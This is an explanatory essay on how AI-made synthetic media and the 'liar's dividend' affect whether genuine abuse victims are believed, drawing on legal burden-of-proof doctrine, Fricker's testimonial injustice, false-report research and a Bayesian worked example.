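# How synthetic media shifts burdens of proof and credibility onto genuine victims

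## What does it mean for the burden of proof to shift onto a victim?

Synthetic media are images, sound recordings and videos made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to look or sound like genuine recordings. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Early deepfakes took some work. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2018) describe in *Deep Fakes* how a New York Times reporter tried to put his own face on the body of the actor Chris Pratt. He gave a desktop program 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, and the result was only half convincing. A few years later, according to an article on the legal site Just Security, many people could produce realistic pictures of events that never happened for as little as $20 a month. *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*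 (Dupré, October 2026) reported that TikTok users were altering real arrest videos so that police officers appeared to kiss and grope the women they were arresting.

In an August 2023 YouGov survey cited in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024), 85 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes. Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026). His estimate is hard to check, but it gives viewers who hear it some reason to question whether the next recording is real.

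Synthetic media may lead people to doubt those who report real abuse. Some victims have a recording that listeners no longer accept. Others are the targets of AI-made images and have to explain pictures of things they never did. Commentators often describe both problems as the burden of proof shifting onto the victim. The phrase comes from law, where it has a fairly exact meaning, and in that sense the burden has shifted very little.

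### Legal burdens and everyday ones

In law, "burden of proof" covers two duties, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor separated in the US Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence at a given point in the proceeding. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence is closely balanced, and it normally rests on whoever is asking for relief. Her case shows how much can hang on it. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities were disputing the school plan that officials had drawn up for him. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district, and the judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. (The Supreme Court finally put the burden back on the parents.)

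In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the complainant, the person who reported the abuse, is a witness with no legal burden of proof. In a civil suit for damages, she must show that her claim is more likely true than not, but that was already the case before deepfakes.

The tactical burden of proof can shift without any change of rule. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, by Prakken and Sartor, uses the term for the position of a party who risks losing an issue unless they bring more evidence. Who bears this burden depends on how strong the evidence looks so far, not on assignment by law, and it can pass between the parties any number of times. In the paper's example, the prosecution in a murder trial has shown a killing and an intent to kill, and the accused then produces evidence of self-defence. The prosecution may now lose unless it answers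 that evidence.

They also point out that much legal argument relies on commonsense generalisations, such as that two witnesses who tell the same story are usually telling the truth. An opponent who does not carry the burden of persuasion only has to raise enough doubt about such a generalisation. "A clear video usually shows something that happened" is another. A prosecutor could once play the video and wait for the accused to explain it. Now the accused can reply that AI makes videos like that, and if the jury might take the reply seriously, the prosecutor needs the phone, the original file or a witness who recognises the room. So far, American judges have not been easily persuaded by the mere suggestion that a video is fake. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI Deception*, reports that such attempts had failed up to August 2025, and Brown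 (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes a similar ruling from Iowa's Supreme Court.

Many victims, though, first report to someone who is not a judge, such as a parent, an employer or a website's moderators. They face a burden of proof there too. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to keep the money. If M stays in doubt, M does nothing, and B wins without having proved anything. Wigmore called A's position "the risk of nonpersuasion". Someone who asks an employer to act against an abusive colleague is in the same position, because if the employer stays in doubt, nothing happens and the colleague benefits.

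Some scholars, including Hahn and Oaksford, think argumentation theorists borrowed the legal concept of burden of proof too hastily. The law fixes in advance what each side must prove and to what standard, whereas an employer or a friend has no such fixed requirements and can start asking for more evidence without announcing it or even noticing. Outside court, then, saying that the burden has shifted can only mean that a listener now wants more support for a report than they would once have wanted for the same report.

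Philosophers disagree about how much support a speaker must provide to be believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main positions. Non-reductionists hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. Reductionists hold that we also need positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. On the non-reductionist view, the burden shifts when a listener treats the mere existence of deepfakes as a reason to doubt a particular speaker. On the reductionist view, listeners always needed positive reasons to believe the speaker, and a recording that used to be enough may no longer be.

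### Three situations

Tomas, an apprentice, leaves his phone filming on a shelf and catches his foreman beating him. He shows the clip to the firm's owner, and the foreman says any teenager could make that with an app. The recording is genuine, but Tomas now has to prove it. He needs evidence that ties the clip to the event, such as the phone with the original file, a doctor's note from the same evening, or a workmate who heard the shouting. He has a reasonable chance of finding some of this, since the beating did take place.

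Leila teaches at a primary school. A former colleague uses an app to turn one of her holiday photographs into a fake nude and sends it to parents, and the head calls her in to ask why she posed for it. The head has taken a fake image as genuine, so Leila has to prove that it is false. She has no original file to hand over, because she never took such a picture. If she is lucky, she can find the holiday photograph that the colleague used. She could also show that the body in the image is not hers, but only by letting her employer compare the two. Otherwise she must prove that something never happened, which lawyers have long called *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof.

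A friend tells Nadia that her former boyfriend showed an AI-made sexual picture of her in a group chat where messages vanish after a day. She goes to the police, and the officer asks to see the picture, but she doesn't have it. When the image is missing, the victim has to prove that it existed before anyone will ask who made it. Nadia's evidence is her friend's word, if the friend is willing to give it.

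Tomas needs the owner to accept that a convincing clip is real, while Leila needs the head to accept that a convincing image is fake. The foreman, who is guilty, and Leila, who is innocent, both defend themselves by saying "That's AI." An employer who becomes readier to believe this defence helps Leila and harms people like Tomas, while one who goes on trusting whatever a picture shows does the reverse. Knowing how easy these images are to make could affect Nadia's credibility either way. It should make her report more plausible, since the boyfriend needed no skill, but it may also remind a listener that an AI image nobody can find is easy to allege. General knowledge of fakes therefore has no single effect on victims, and a finding about one of these situations may not apply to the others.

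### The liar's dividend

The foreman's reply is an example of what Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend. Because everyone knows that fakes exist, a guilty person can benefit from calling genuine evidence fake. They posted the argument online in July 2018, at the end of a long survey of the harms that deepfakes might do. The earlier harms all involve using a deepfake to convince people of an event that never occurred, while the liar's dividend comes from denying one that did.

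*Deep Fakes* describes two ways an accused person can deny an accusation. The first is to produce a fake recording that contradicts it, which is risky because somebody may expose the fake. The second is to denounce a genuine recording as a deepfake, which takes no technology, only an audience that already believes convincing fakes are possible. The paper concludes that the liar's dividend flows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes", so a campaign to warn people about false recordings also prepares them to doubt true ones. It also predicts that existing habits of mind will help the liar. People tend to accept what pleases them and ignore what contradicts their beliefs, and deepfakes give them an excuse to do so.

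They are worried here about public life, and soon turn to President Trump's use of the phrase "fake news" and the advantage that authoritarian leaders gain when people stop trusting what they see and hear. But the liar doesn't have to be famous. The same thing can happen in a workplace or a family if there is a genuine recording, an accused person with a motive to deny it, and listeners who have heard of deepfakes. Goldstein and Lohn, who are writing about elections, also say that "public figures and private citizens alike" can exploit the uncertainty.

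Private victims may be worse placed than public ones. *Deep Fakes* opens with Emma González, who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and became a campaigner for gun control. Someone altered a photograph of González tearing up a shooting target so that it appeared to show González tearing up the US Constitution. Many people believed the fake, but the harm was limited, partly because the genuine picture was already widely circulated and partly because journalists debunked the false one. Tomas's clip has never been in circulation, and no journalist is likely to investigate it. Goldstein and Lohn observe that an event with many eyewitnesses is harder to deny than a moment that only one or a few people captured. Most abuse happens in front of few people or none. The riskier tactic of replying with a fake recording also becomes safer in private disputes. Chesney and Citron thought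 the risk lower where the media are not involved and nobody nearby seems able to expose the fraud.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller liar's dividend in private life. A foreman may not have supporters who want to believe his denial, as a politician does. His workmates know both him and Tomas, so they can judge by more than the clip. Chesney and Citron were making a prediction and had no measurements of either kind of case, so any estimate of the effect's size has to come from the later experiments and court records.

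### When doubt becomes unfair

If video is weaker evidence than it was in 2010, it is reasonable for a listener to rely on it somewhat less, even though that is hard on Tomas. A credibility deficit exists when a listener believes a speaker less than the evidence warrants. The firm's owner would be guilty of this if he dismissed the clip, the doctor's note and the workmate who heard the shouting, all because deepfakes exist.

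Testimonial injustice is a narrower idea. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term for a credibility deficit caused by the listener's prejudice about who is speaking. A police officer who doubts Nadia because he thinks young women invent stories about former boyfriends wrongs her in this way. An officer who would doubt anyone without a picture may be making a bad mistake, but not because of prejudice.

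Prejudice and careful doubt can be difficult to tell apart in practice, because "it could be AI" sounds respectable from either kind of listener. Human rights workers writing in Just Security fear a similar pattern in their own field. People who film abuses would have to prove that every clip is real, while those responsible could call the clips fake without consequence, and the people with the least power would again be the least believed.

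The question is whether general knowledge of fakes lowers belief in true reports, by how much, and for whom. The YouGov figure does not measure this, because people can worry about deepfakes and still believe a colleague who shows them a video. Evidence that warnings make people reject more fakes would not be enough either, because people might also reject more genuine material. Goldstein and Lohn distinguish scepticism, which lowers belief in true and false material alike, from discernment, the ability to tell one from the other. For Tomas, the relevant comparison is between the share of people who reject a genuine recording after hearing about fakes and the share who would have rejected it anyway. An average can also hide differences between complainants. A small average drop in belief might consist of no change for a complainant whom listeners already trusted and a steep fall for one they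 were inclined to doubt.

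## Were people who reported abuse believed before AI-made media existed?

Many people who reported abuse were not believed, although nobody has managed to count how many truthful reports were rejected. The best evidence concerns women who told the police that someone had raped them. Researchers have compared officers' estimates of how many reports are false with case files, and many officers' estimates were several times too high. The evidence on violence between partners comes largely from what lawyers and researchers have seen in their own work. None of this evidence covers a beating in a workshop, so it applies to Tomas only by analogy. Still, any harm that deepfakes do to complainants is in addition to this older disbelief.

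### Prejudice and credibility

Fricker (2007) argues in *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, that listeners rely on stereotypes to decide, often within seconds, how far to trust a speaker. Some stereotypes are reliable, such as a patient's assumption that doctors know about medicine. Others carry a prejudice against the speaker and lead to testimonial injustice, in which the speaker loses credibility. The loss is usually modest. Few people reject a plainly believable statement because of, say, the speaker's accent, but prejudice can stop a listener from believing someone whose credibility is borderline.

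One of Fricker's examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, and Dickie's father tells her, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He means well and may not notice that he is using her sex to silence her. Fricker thinks stereotypes work through a shared imagination, so the idea that women are irrational can influence both him and Marge even if they would reject it when asked.

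Fricker's central example is harsher. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, Tom Robinson, a black man, is wrongly accused of raping a young white woman and stands trial in Alabama in 1935. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since boyhood. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because prejudice has damaged their ability to judge what he tells them.

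A credibility deficit can also come from an honest mistake. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a fellow academic online, finds him in a medical department and takes him for a doctor. The ethicist gives little weight to his views on moral philosophy, though he is an ethicist too. Even if she had searched carelessly, Fricker would call this a stupid mistake, not a testimonial injustice, because nothing ethically bad lay behind it.

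Fricker also distinguishes incidental injustices from systematic ones. Referees at a science journal who are prejudiced against a certain method may ruin an author's career, but the prejudice is confined to the journal. Robinson faces prejudice at work, in the legal system and in everyday life, so Fricker treats his case as systematic.

### Reports that nobody makes

Fricker's cases start when somebody speaks, but Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, also considers people who hold back. The Feminist Wire, an online magazine that interviewed her, quotes her definitions of two kinds of silencing. Testimonial quieting happens when an audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows things. In testimonial smothering, speakers limit their account to what they think the audience can take in. Nadia might do this by telling the police that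 her former boyfriend is pestering her but leaving out the picture, because she doesn't expect the officer to understand why it matters.

Smothering is hard to study because it leaves no rejected report to examine. Figures on unreported crime give only a rough idea of its possible scale. *False Allegations of Sexual Assault* (Lisak, Gardinier and colleagues, 2010) cites estimates that between 64 and 96 percent of victims never report, and names the expectation of suspicion or disbelief as a major reason. The legal scholar Tuerkheimer (2017), in *Incredible Women*, gives US Justice Department estimates for women aged 18 to 24. About 20 percent of college students and 32 percent of non-students went to the police after a sexual assault. Nearly one in five non-students and 9 percent of students gave as a reason for not reporting that the police would not or could not help. About a quarter of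 each group called the assault a personal matter. These answers do not show how many women stayed silent because they expected disbelief, since someone may also expect no help from an officer who believes them.

### The credibility discount

Tuerkheimer's main subject is what she calls the credibility discount. The idea is close to Fricker's, but Tuerkheimer uses it to describe how a whole legal system treats women who report rape. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, she splits credibility into the trustworthiness of the speaker and the plausibility of the story. Listeners should judge these separately but often don't. A listener who distrusts the speaker looks for inconsistencies, finds a few, and decides the story is unlikely, then trusts the speaker even less.

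American law long treated women who reported rape with suspicion. In 1886 New York barred rape convictions based on the complainant's word alone, and other states soon adopted similar rules, though a jury could convict someone of murder on the testimony of a single witness. Courts also treated a late report as a sign of lying. Utah's Supreme Court reasoned in 1900 that a woman who had been raped would naturally tell a relative or friend at the earliest opportunity. Judges warned jurors to examine a complainant's testimony with caution, in words that go back to the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale, who called rape "an accusation easily to be made and hard to be proved". The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law approved in 1962, included all of these measures and barred prosecution if the victim had not complained within three months. The prosecution still formally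 carried the burden of proof, but where these rules applied, a woman with no witness and no visible injury might have no case.

Most of these rules are gone. By 2015 only South Carolina kept a prompt-complaint requirement, which applied just to marital rape, while Texas had a modified version. Thirteen states still required corroboration in narrow circumstances, such as when the complainant's testimony contradicted itself. Tuerkheimer argues that the distrust then moved into the habits of police officers and prosecutors, who close cases early. Prosecutors may add to it by guessing how sceptical a jury will be. The old statutes and judgments are strong evidence of what lawmakers and judges thought about complainants, but weaker evidence of how many truthful women lost their cases as a result.

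Civil cases can depend even more on one person's word. *Discounting Women* (Epstein and Goodman, 2019) examines protection orders, which a judge can issue to keep an abusive partner away. In roughly 80 percent of these and related family cases, neither side has a lawyer, and hardly anyone can pay for an investigator, so the outcome usually depends on whether the judge believes the woman asking for protection. Epstein and Goodman argue that judges find true accounts implausible because they do not understand trauma or the practical constraints on survivors' lives. Judges may also misread a woman's manner in court or suspect that she wants an advantage in a custody dispute.

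Their argument draws on legal, psychological and philosophical writing and on long experience. Each has worked in the field for more than 25 years, and Epstein has represented, or closely supervised the representation of, more than 750 people seeking protection orders. She saw those cases as an advocate for one side, and an advocate cannot always know whether a client who lost was telling the truth. They concentrate on straight women but add that people often dismiss or even ridicule men who report abuse by a partner.

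### Police estimates and measured rates

Studies of American police suggest that many officers think false complaints of sexual assault are common. In one survey that Tuerkheimer cites, of nearly 900 officers, more than half put the share of complainants who lie at between 10 and 50 percent, and another tenth put it higher. In a separate study, more than half of the detectives interviewed thought that 40 to 80 percent of complaints were false. Experience seems to have mattered, since most detectives with more than eight years in the job thought the number was low or below 10 percent. *Police Officers' Rape Myth Acceptance* (Venema, 2018) surveyed 174 officers in one department in the Great Lakes region and also found very high estimates of false reports. Those officers showed low to moderate agreement with rape myths in general, and agreed most with the ones about victims lying. All three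 studies record opinions, which officers may not act on.

To test these opinions, researchers need a definition of a false report. Lisak and colleagues used the one issued by the International Association of Chiefs of Police, under which a report is false only if a thorough investigation produces evidence that nobody committed or attempted a crime. A report is not false merely because the complainant withdraws it, reports late, was drunk or contradicts herself, or because evidence for the assault is lacking. Police categories can blur this distinction. An often-quoted FBI figure of 8 percent for 1997 covers "unfounded" reports, which also include truthful accounts of events that do not meet the legal definition of the crime.

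Lisak and colleagues applied the strict definition to all 136 sexual assaults reported to the police of a large university in the northeastern United States between 1998 and 2007. Two pairs of researchers coded the case summaries independently, then questioned senior investigators, who brought the complete files, before choosing final codes. The pairs agreed on about 95 percent of cases. They coded eight reports, or 5.9 percent, as false. Three of the eight complainants had clearly admitted inventing the report, and the team described another of the eight cases as ambiguous. Of the remaining reports, 48 led to a referral for prosecution or discipline, 61 did not proceed, and 19 contained too little information to classify.

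Other studies that Lisak and colleagues consider credible found that between 2.1 and 10.9 percent of reports were false. In *Assessing Police Classifications of Sexual Assault Reports*, Ferguson and Malouff (2016) pooled seven studies in which researchers had evaluated the cases themselves, and found a rate of 5.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 3.0 to 8.9). The figures are not perfectly comparable. A Los Angeles study that Tuerkheimer praises put the rate at 4.5 percent, but its definition of a false report could also cover a report for which there was no evidence that the crime had occurred.

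Some of these studies also found that officers disbelieved people without good grounds. In a large British study from 2005, police had labelled 216 of 2,643 rape reports as false. When researchers applied the police's own rules, only 67 qualified, or 2.5 percent of all the reports. Officers had labelled some reports false because the complainants were mentally ill, had been drinking or had given inconsistent statements. In Toronto in 1970, police accepted only 42 of 116 rape reports as well founded. Researchers reviewed the rest and found apparent evidence against a rape in 12, only seven of which the alleged victims had reported themselves. These findings are better evidence of disbelief than an opinion survey because they show what officers did with real cases.

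### Reports that stay unproven

Investigators never establish whether most reports are true or false. Of the 136 at the American university, 80 either did not proceed or lacked basic information. An officer who assumes that the complainants in such cases are lying will arrive at a very high figure for false reports. It is also a mistake to conclude from a figure of 5.9 percent false that the other 94.1 percent were true. Ferguson and Malouff, in a passage quoted in Nuzzo's *False Rape Allegations in the United States, 2006-2010*, write that their conservative definition is "not meant to imply that all other cases are true reports".

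In The Justice Gap's *Just how rare are false allegations of sexual assault?*, the criminologist Ros Burnett describes a review by the Australian policy researchers Tom Nankivell and John Papadimitriou of the seven studies that Ferguson and Malouff pooled. They argue that the published rates of false reports are lower bounds, because each assumes that there are none among the withdrawn complaints, the cases with insufficient evidence and the acquittals. Under assumptions they consider modest, the rate in the 2005 British sample would easily exceed 10 percent and could approach 15. They also conclude that most reports are true and that no credible evidence shows women routinely inventing assaults. In *A false consensus*, a submission to an Australian law reform inquiry, Papadimitriou and Nankivell (2024) add that there is no robust way to determine the rate.

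The share of false reports in the university figures depends heavily on the unsettled cases. If one in ten of those 80 reports were false, the number of false reports would double to 16 of 136, or about 12 percent. If one in four were, the share would be about 21 percent. To reach 40 percent, where many detectives' estimates began, nearly three in five of the unsettled reports would have to be false, assuming every report that led to a referral was true. The detectives' guesses are therefore hard to defend, although nobody can say exactly how far off they were.

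### Who met with the most doubt

Lisak and colleagues summarise studies from several countries suggesting that some officers are more suspicious of complainants who knew their attacker, had been drinking or waited before reporting. About two-thirds of the university reports involved someone the victim knew, so the most common kind of case was one that some officers tend to suspect. Members of the public hold similar expectations. *Chuck her on a lie detector*, a report from ANROWS, Australia's national research organisation on violence against women, describes the "genuine victim" people imagine as someone who behaves well, fights back, shows distress and goes promptly to the police.

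Tuerkheimer goes further and argues that officers most readily doubt the kinds of report least likely to be false, naming those that involve acquaintances or alcohol. Her source is a news article, and the claim needs better support.

She also argues that police respond especially badly to women of colour, immigrants, poor women, sex workers and LGBTQ people. Much of her support comes from a 2015 American Civil Liberties Union survey of more than 900 advocates, service providers and lawyers, who see many cases but probably a disproportionate share of those that went wrong. A study in Detroit provides firmer evidence on some of these groups. Researchers counted more than 11,000 rape kits (physical samples taken from victims after an assault) in police storage and studied the handling of 1,600 in detail. Officers said in interviews that an untested kit usually meant they had already decided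 not to pursue the case. Police and laboratory staff tended to regard teenagers, suspected prostitutes and women who knew their attacker as not credible or not worth the resources. The study's wording does not show whether officers shelved a kit because they thought the woman was lying or because they believed her and did not care.

A complainant's race, and that of the man she accuses, can also raise her credibility. Tilton (2022), in *Rape Myths, Catastrophe, and Credibility*, observes that people who tend to dismiss women's allegations often take a white woman's accusation against a black man very seriously. Tuerkheimer notes the same exception, and quotes the judge in the Scottsboro case, a 1930s prosecution of young black men in Alabama, who spoke of "a very strong presumption" that a white woman would not have consented. She also cites research suggesting that jurors are more willing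 to convict when the victim is white than when she is black.

### Doubt and the wrongly accused

A jury that believes an accuser too readily can ruin an innocent man, as Robinson's jury did. The Model Penal Code defended the corroboration rule with false accusations in mind, as an attempt to tilt cases of one person's word against another's towards the defendant. Burnett, who writes that she has been a victim of rape, has studied wrongful allegations for 12 years and knows of hundreds of cases in which someone turned out to be falsely accused, including through honest mistakes such as identifying the wrong man. Even if only 5 percent of reports are false, the people they accuse still need protection, and it does not help them to hear that cases like theirs are as rare as hen's teeth, a comparison Burnett objects to.

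Fricker and Tuerkheimer can accept most of this. Fricker says listeners should match credibility to the evidence, a rule that protects Robinson as much as any complainant. Tuerkheimer accepts that some allegations are false and that others are true but impossible to prove. She objects to investigators who start by assuming the complainant is lying and then look for confirmation.

One of her examples is Lara McLeod, whom police in Virginia arrested in 2011 for falsely reporting a rape. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. According to the police record, the detective never checked whether the man had come to the authorities' attention before, or asked for security footage from a shop where McLeod had told him the man took her during an argument. The footage might have supported either of them. The police chief eventually admitted that his officers had taken shortcuts, but added that women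 do lie about rape.

Dismissing a report early may spare an innocent man an investigation, but it does not clear him, as a proper investigation can. The chiefs of police require such an investigation before anyone calls a report false. The criminal standard of proof also protects the accused at trial, while police need only probable cause to arrest him. Leila, who is also wrongly accused, would benefit from the same care.

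### What a recording could do

When listeners distrust a complainant, she has little chance of persuading them by talking, because they judge each new statement by their opinion of her. A recording can still persuade them. An officer who dislikes Nadia and thinks her unreliable may still hear a threat in a voicemail she plays him, because he doesn't have to rely on her word.

Tuerkheimer thinks that in cases about consent, the complainant's account almost always outweighs the other evidence. She names filmed assaults as a prime exception. In the case against four former football players at Vanderbilt University, the court admitted photographs and video from the defendants' phones. Victims can't count on having such evidence, because it depends on somebody filming the assault and the police finding the file.

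Most complainants have had less conclusive evidence than a film of the assault. Epstein and Goodman list voicemails, photographs, texts and social media posts as the evidence that a survivor of domestic violence typically has. She may have deleted it by accident or because she could not bear to keep it, and she has little time to recover it because a hearing usually follows within two or three weeks. A photograph of a bruise does not show who caused it, and friendly messages to the alleged attacker may count against her. Tuerkheimer adds that people interpret supporting evidence according to their first impression of the complainant, so a weak recording may not help a woman they already distrust.

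A complainant whom listeners already trusted often did not need a recording to be believed. A teenager, or a woman who had been drinking with the man she accused, needed one more and would probably lose more if listeners stopped accepting recordings. This is an inference from older research, which mostly studied cases that predate deepfakes.

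## Why might knowing that recordings can be faked weaken a true report?

A recording can help a distrusted complainant because listeners can believe it without believing her. Once they know that AI can make convincing recordings, they have some reason to ask where this one came from, and they often have to trust her to accept the answer. Philosophers disagree about how much harm this reasoning does. Most had politicians and news footage in mind, so some of their arguments don't apply well to Tomas and Nadia.

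### Recordings as a backstop

People learn most of what they know from others. The philosopher Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that this works partly because anyone who tells us something implies that they mean it and know what they are talking about. Fear of being known as liars or idiots if they regularly mislead others gives even dishonest people a reason not to. Recordings provide a further check, which she calls the epistemic backstop ("epistemic" means related to knowledge).

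A recording can settle a dispute about what somebody has already said, which Rini calls acute correction. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released an audio recording from her phone. Fukuda admitted the voice might sound like his but claimed he couldn't tell, because "I can only hear my voice through my own body". The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned.

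Recordings also influence people before they speak, because someone who knows that a camera may have caught an event has a reason to describe it accurately. Rini calls this passive regulation and thinks it matters more than acute correction. She suspects that people give false accounts much less often than they did before recording became widespread, but has no measurements to show it.

She accepts that the backstop may cover only public events, since most people don't expect anyone to record what they say at home. Passive regulation therefore probably never did much for victims of private abuse. Tomas's foreman did not expect a camera in the workshop, and Tomas could correct the foreman's denial only because he had left a phone on a shelf.

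Rini expects the problem to begin with what she calls backstop crises, in which a recording surfaces, the person in it calls it a deepfake, and nobody can settle whether it is one. She imagines an audio recording, released late in the 2020 presidential campaign, of Donald Trump colluding with Russian agents. She doesn't admire Trump and had strong reasons to suspect him, but says she would seriously doubt the recording because many people would have a motive to forge it. After enough of these episodes, she fears, people will "reflexively distrust all recordings".

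Rini explains what viewers would lose by borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of photography. Queen Victoria's Pekingese, Looty, was painted in oils in 1861 and photographed in 1865. Anyone relying on the painting to know what Looty looked like has to trust the painter's skill and honesty, much as they would trust a spoken description. The photograph requires far less trust in the photographer, so it is closer to seeing the dog for oneself. If viewers start to treat recordings like paintings, Rini writes, recordings will be "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator".

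This step in the argument matters most to complainants. A police officer who distrusts Nadia could still hear the threat in a voicemail she played him. But if he thinks she may have made the voicemail herself, he will distrust the recording too. Rini adds in a footnote that reliable video has sometimes let marginalised people confront a public that did not believe them, citing smartphone footage of American police brutality against Black people. They would lose that advantage if people stopped trusting video.

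### How much information a video carries

Video is often the next best thing to seeing an event for yourself, the philosopher Don Fallis writes in *Seeing is not believing*. He thinks deepfakes make it a less good substitute, and his paper *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) explains why using a technical definition of information. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) quotes this definition, under which a signal carries information about a state of the world if it is more likely to appear when that state holds than when it doesn't. The greater the difference, the more information it carries.

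Deepfakes make it more likely that a video of an event will exist although the event never happened, so every video carries less information, including the genuine ones. In the same way, a smoke alarm that also goes off when somebody makes toast is weaker evidence of a fire, even when there is one. How much information videos lose depends on how many convincing fakes there are and how well viewers can spot them. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that if deepfakes became cheap and easy, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

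Fallis and Rini both compare recordings with handmade pictures, but Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, points out that Fallis describes a change of degree and Rini a change of kind. If a clip only loses some of its information, as in Fallis's account, it still counts for something whoever presents it, and the loss is a nuisance for everyone with a recording. In Rini's account, viewers treat the clip as testimony, so it counts for about as much as its owner's word, and the loss falls hardest on people whose word already counted for little.

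### A worked example

Even a change of degree can hurt some complainants much more than others. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should move a listener. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a listener who is 95 percent sure has odds of 19 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Fallis's definition of information compares the same two probabilities as the likelihood ratio.

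Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that 40 percent of people who truthfully report abuse have a recording of it, and that 1 percent of people who report falsely produce one. A true report is then 40 times as likely as a false one to come with a recording, a likelihood ratio of 40. If AI tools raise the share of false reporters who produce a recording to 20 percent, the ratio falls to 2.

Two listeners hear the same true report. Before seeing the recording, one trusts the complainant and is 95 percent sure the report is true (odds of 19), while the other doubts her and is 30 percent sure (odds of about 0.43). Under the old ratio, the recording raises the trusting listener's odds to 760, or 99.9 percent, and the doubting listener's to about 17, or 94 percent. Under the new ratio, the trusting listener ends at odds of 38, or 97 percent, and the doubting one at 0.86, or 46 percent. The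 table adds some values in between.

| Share of false reporters who produce a recording | Likelihood ratio | Listener who starts at 95% | Listener who starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 2% | 20 | 99.7% | 90% |
| 5% | 8 | 99.3% | 77% |
| 20% | 2 | 97.4% | 46% |
| 40% | 1 | 95% | 30% |

The change barely affects the trusting listener, but the doubting listener goes from near certainty to thinking the report is more likely false than true. The two were 65 points apart before seeing any recording. The old recording narrowed that gap to about 5 points, but the new one narrows it only to 51. If the doubting listener started at 30 percent out of prejudice, the old recording would have corrected most of that error, while the new one corrects little of it.

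Someone who starts at 30 percent isn't necessarily prejudiced. He may know nothing about the people involved, or have heard a plausible denial. But the arithmetic is the same, and so is the harm to the complainant.

Other evidence can make up some of the loss, because likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a workmate's account of hearing shouts is five times as probable if the foreman beat Tomas than if he didn't. Combined with the clip, which now has a ratio of 2, the account gives a ratio of 10 and raises the doubting listener's estimate that the beating happened to 81 percent. The account adds less if the firm's owner suspects that Tomas and the workmate invented the story together.

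The spread of fake recordings should slightly help complainants who have no recording. On the original numbers, 60 percent of truthful reporters and 99 percent of false ones had no recording, so lacking one lowered the doubting listener's estimate that a report was true from 30 percent to 21. When a fifth of false reporters have a recording, lacking one lowers it only to 24 percent. But a listener would have to reason carefully to give complainants even this small benefit, and one who has just learned about deepfakes may ask for more proof instead.

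### Possible fakes and probable ones

"It could be AI" is true of almost any clip, so saying it doesn't help a listener tell real clips from fake ones. In the example, the true report is weakened because 20 percent of false reporters produce a recording. To estimate that share, the firm's owner would need to know how often people in Tomas's position who invent a beating also fabricate a video of it. Cheap software must push the share up, but many people who would lie might still hesitate to forge evidence, if only because investigators can examine a forgery.

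A large rise in the share can also have little effect. If the share doubles from 1 percent to 2, the doubting listener's confidence should fall only from 94 percent to 90.

There are few good figures on how often accusers forge recordings. Studies of false reports to the police, such as the American university study that classed 5.9 percent as false, count false complaints, not forged recordings. Diamantis and colleagues searched American case law in September 2024 and found only 20 cases that mentioned deepfakes. They knew of no reported decision finding that a party had got a deepfake into evidence, though they warn that courts may have missed some. They also describe a British custody case in which a mother used deepfake audio to make her former husband seem a danger to their children, so forgery by an accuser does happen, but one case can't show how often.

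Hany Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake doesn't help either. It covers material that spreads online, often because somebody made it to spread, so it doesn't apply to a clip that has never left an apprentice's phone. An owner who applies it to Tomas's clip is making a statistical mistake, even if he has no prejudice against apprentices.

There can be real evidence that a particular recording is fake. The workshop in the clip might have a door in the wrong place, or Tomas might be unable to explain why the original file is missing. Either is more likely if he forged the clip than if he filmed it, so either should lower the owner's confidence.

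The foreman's denial gives the owner much less information, because an innocent foreman would certainly call the clip a fake and a guilty one has every reason to do the same. If all innocent people in his position and 80 percent of guilty ones would call it a fake, the denial multiplies the odds that he beat Tomas by 0.8, which hardly matters unless the owner was already undecided.

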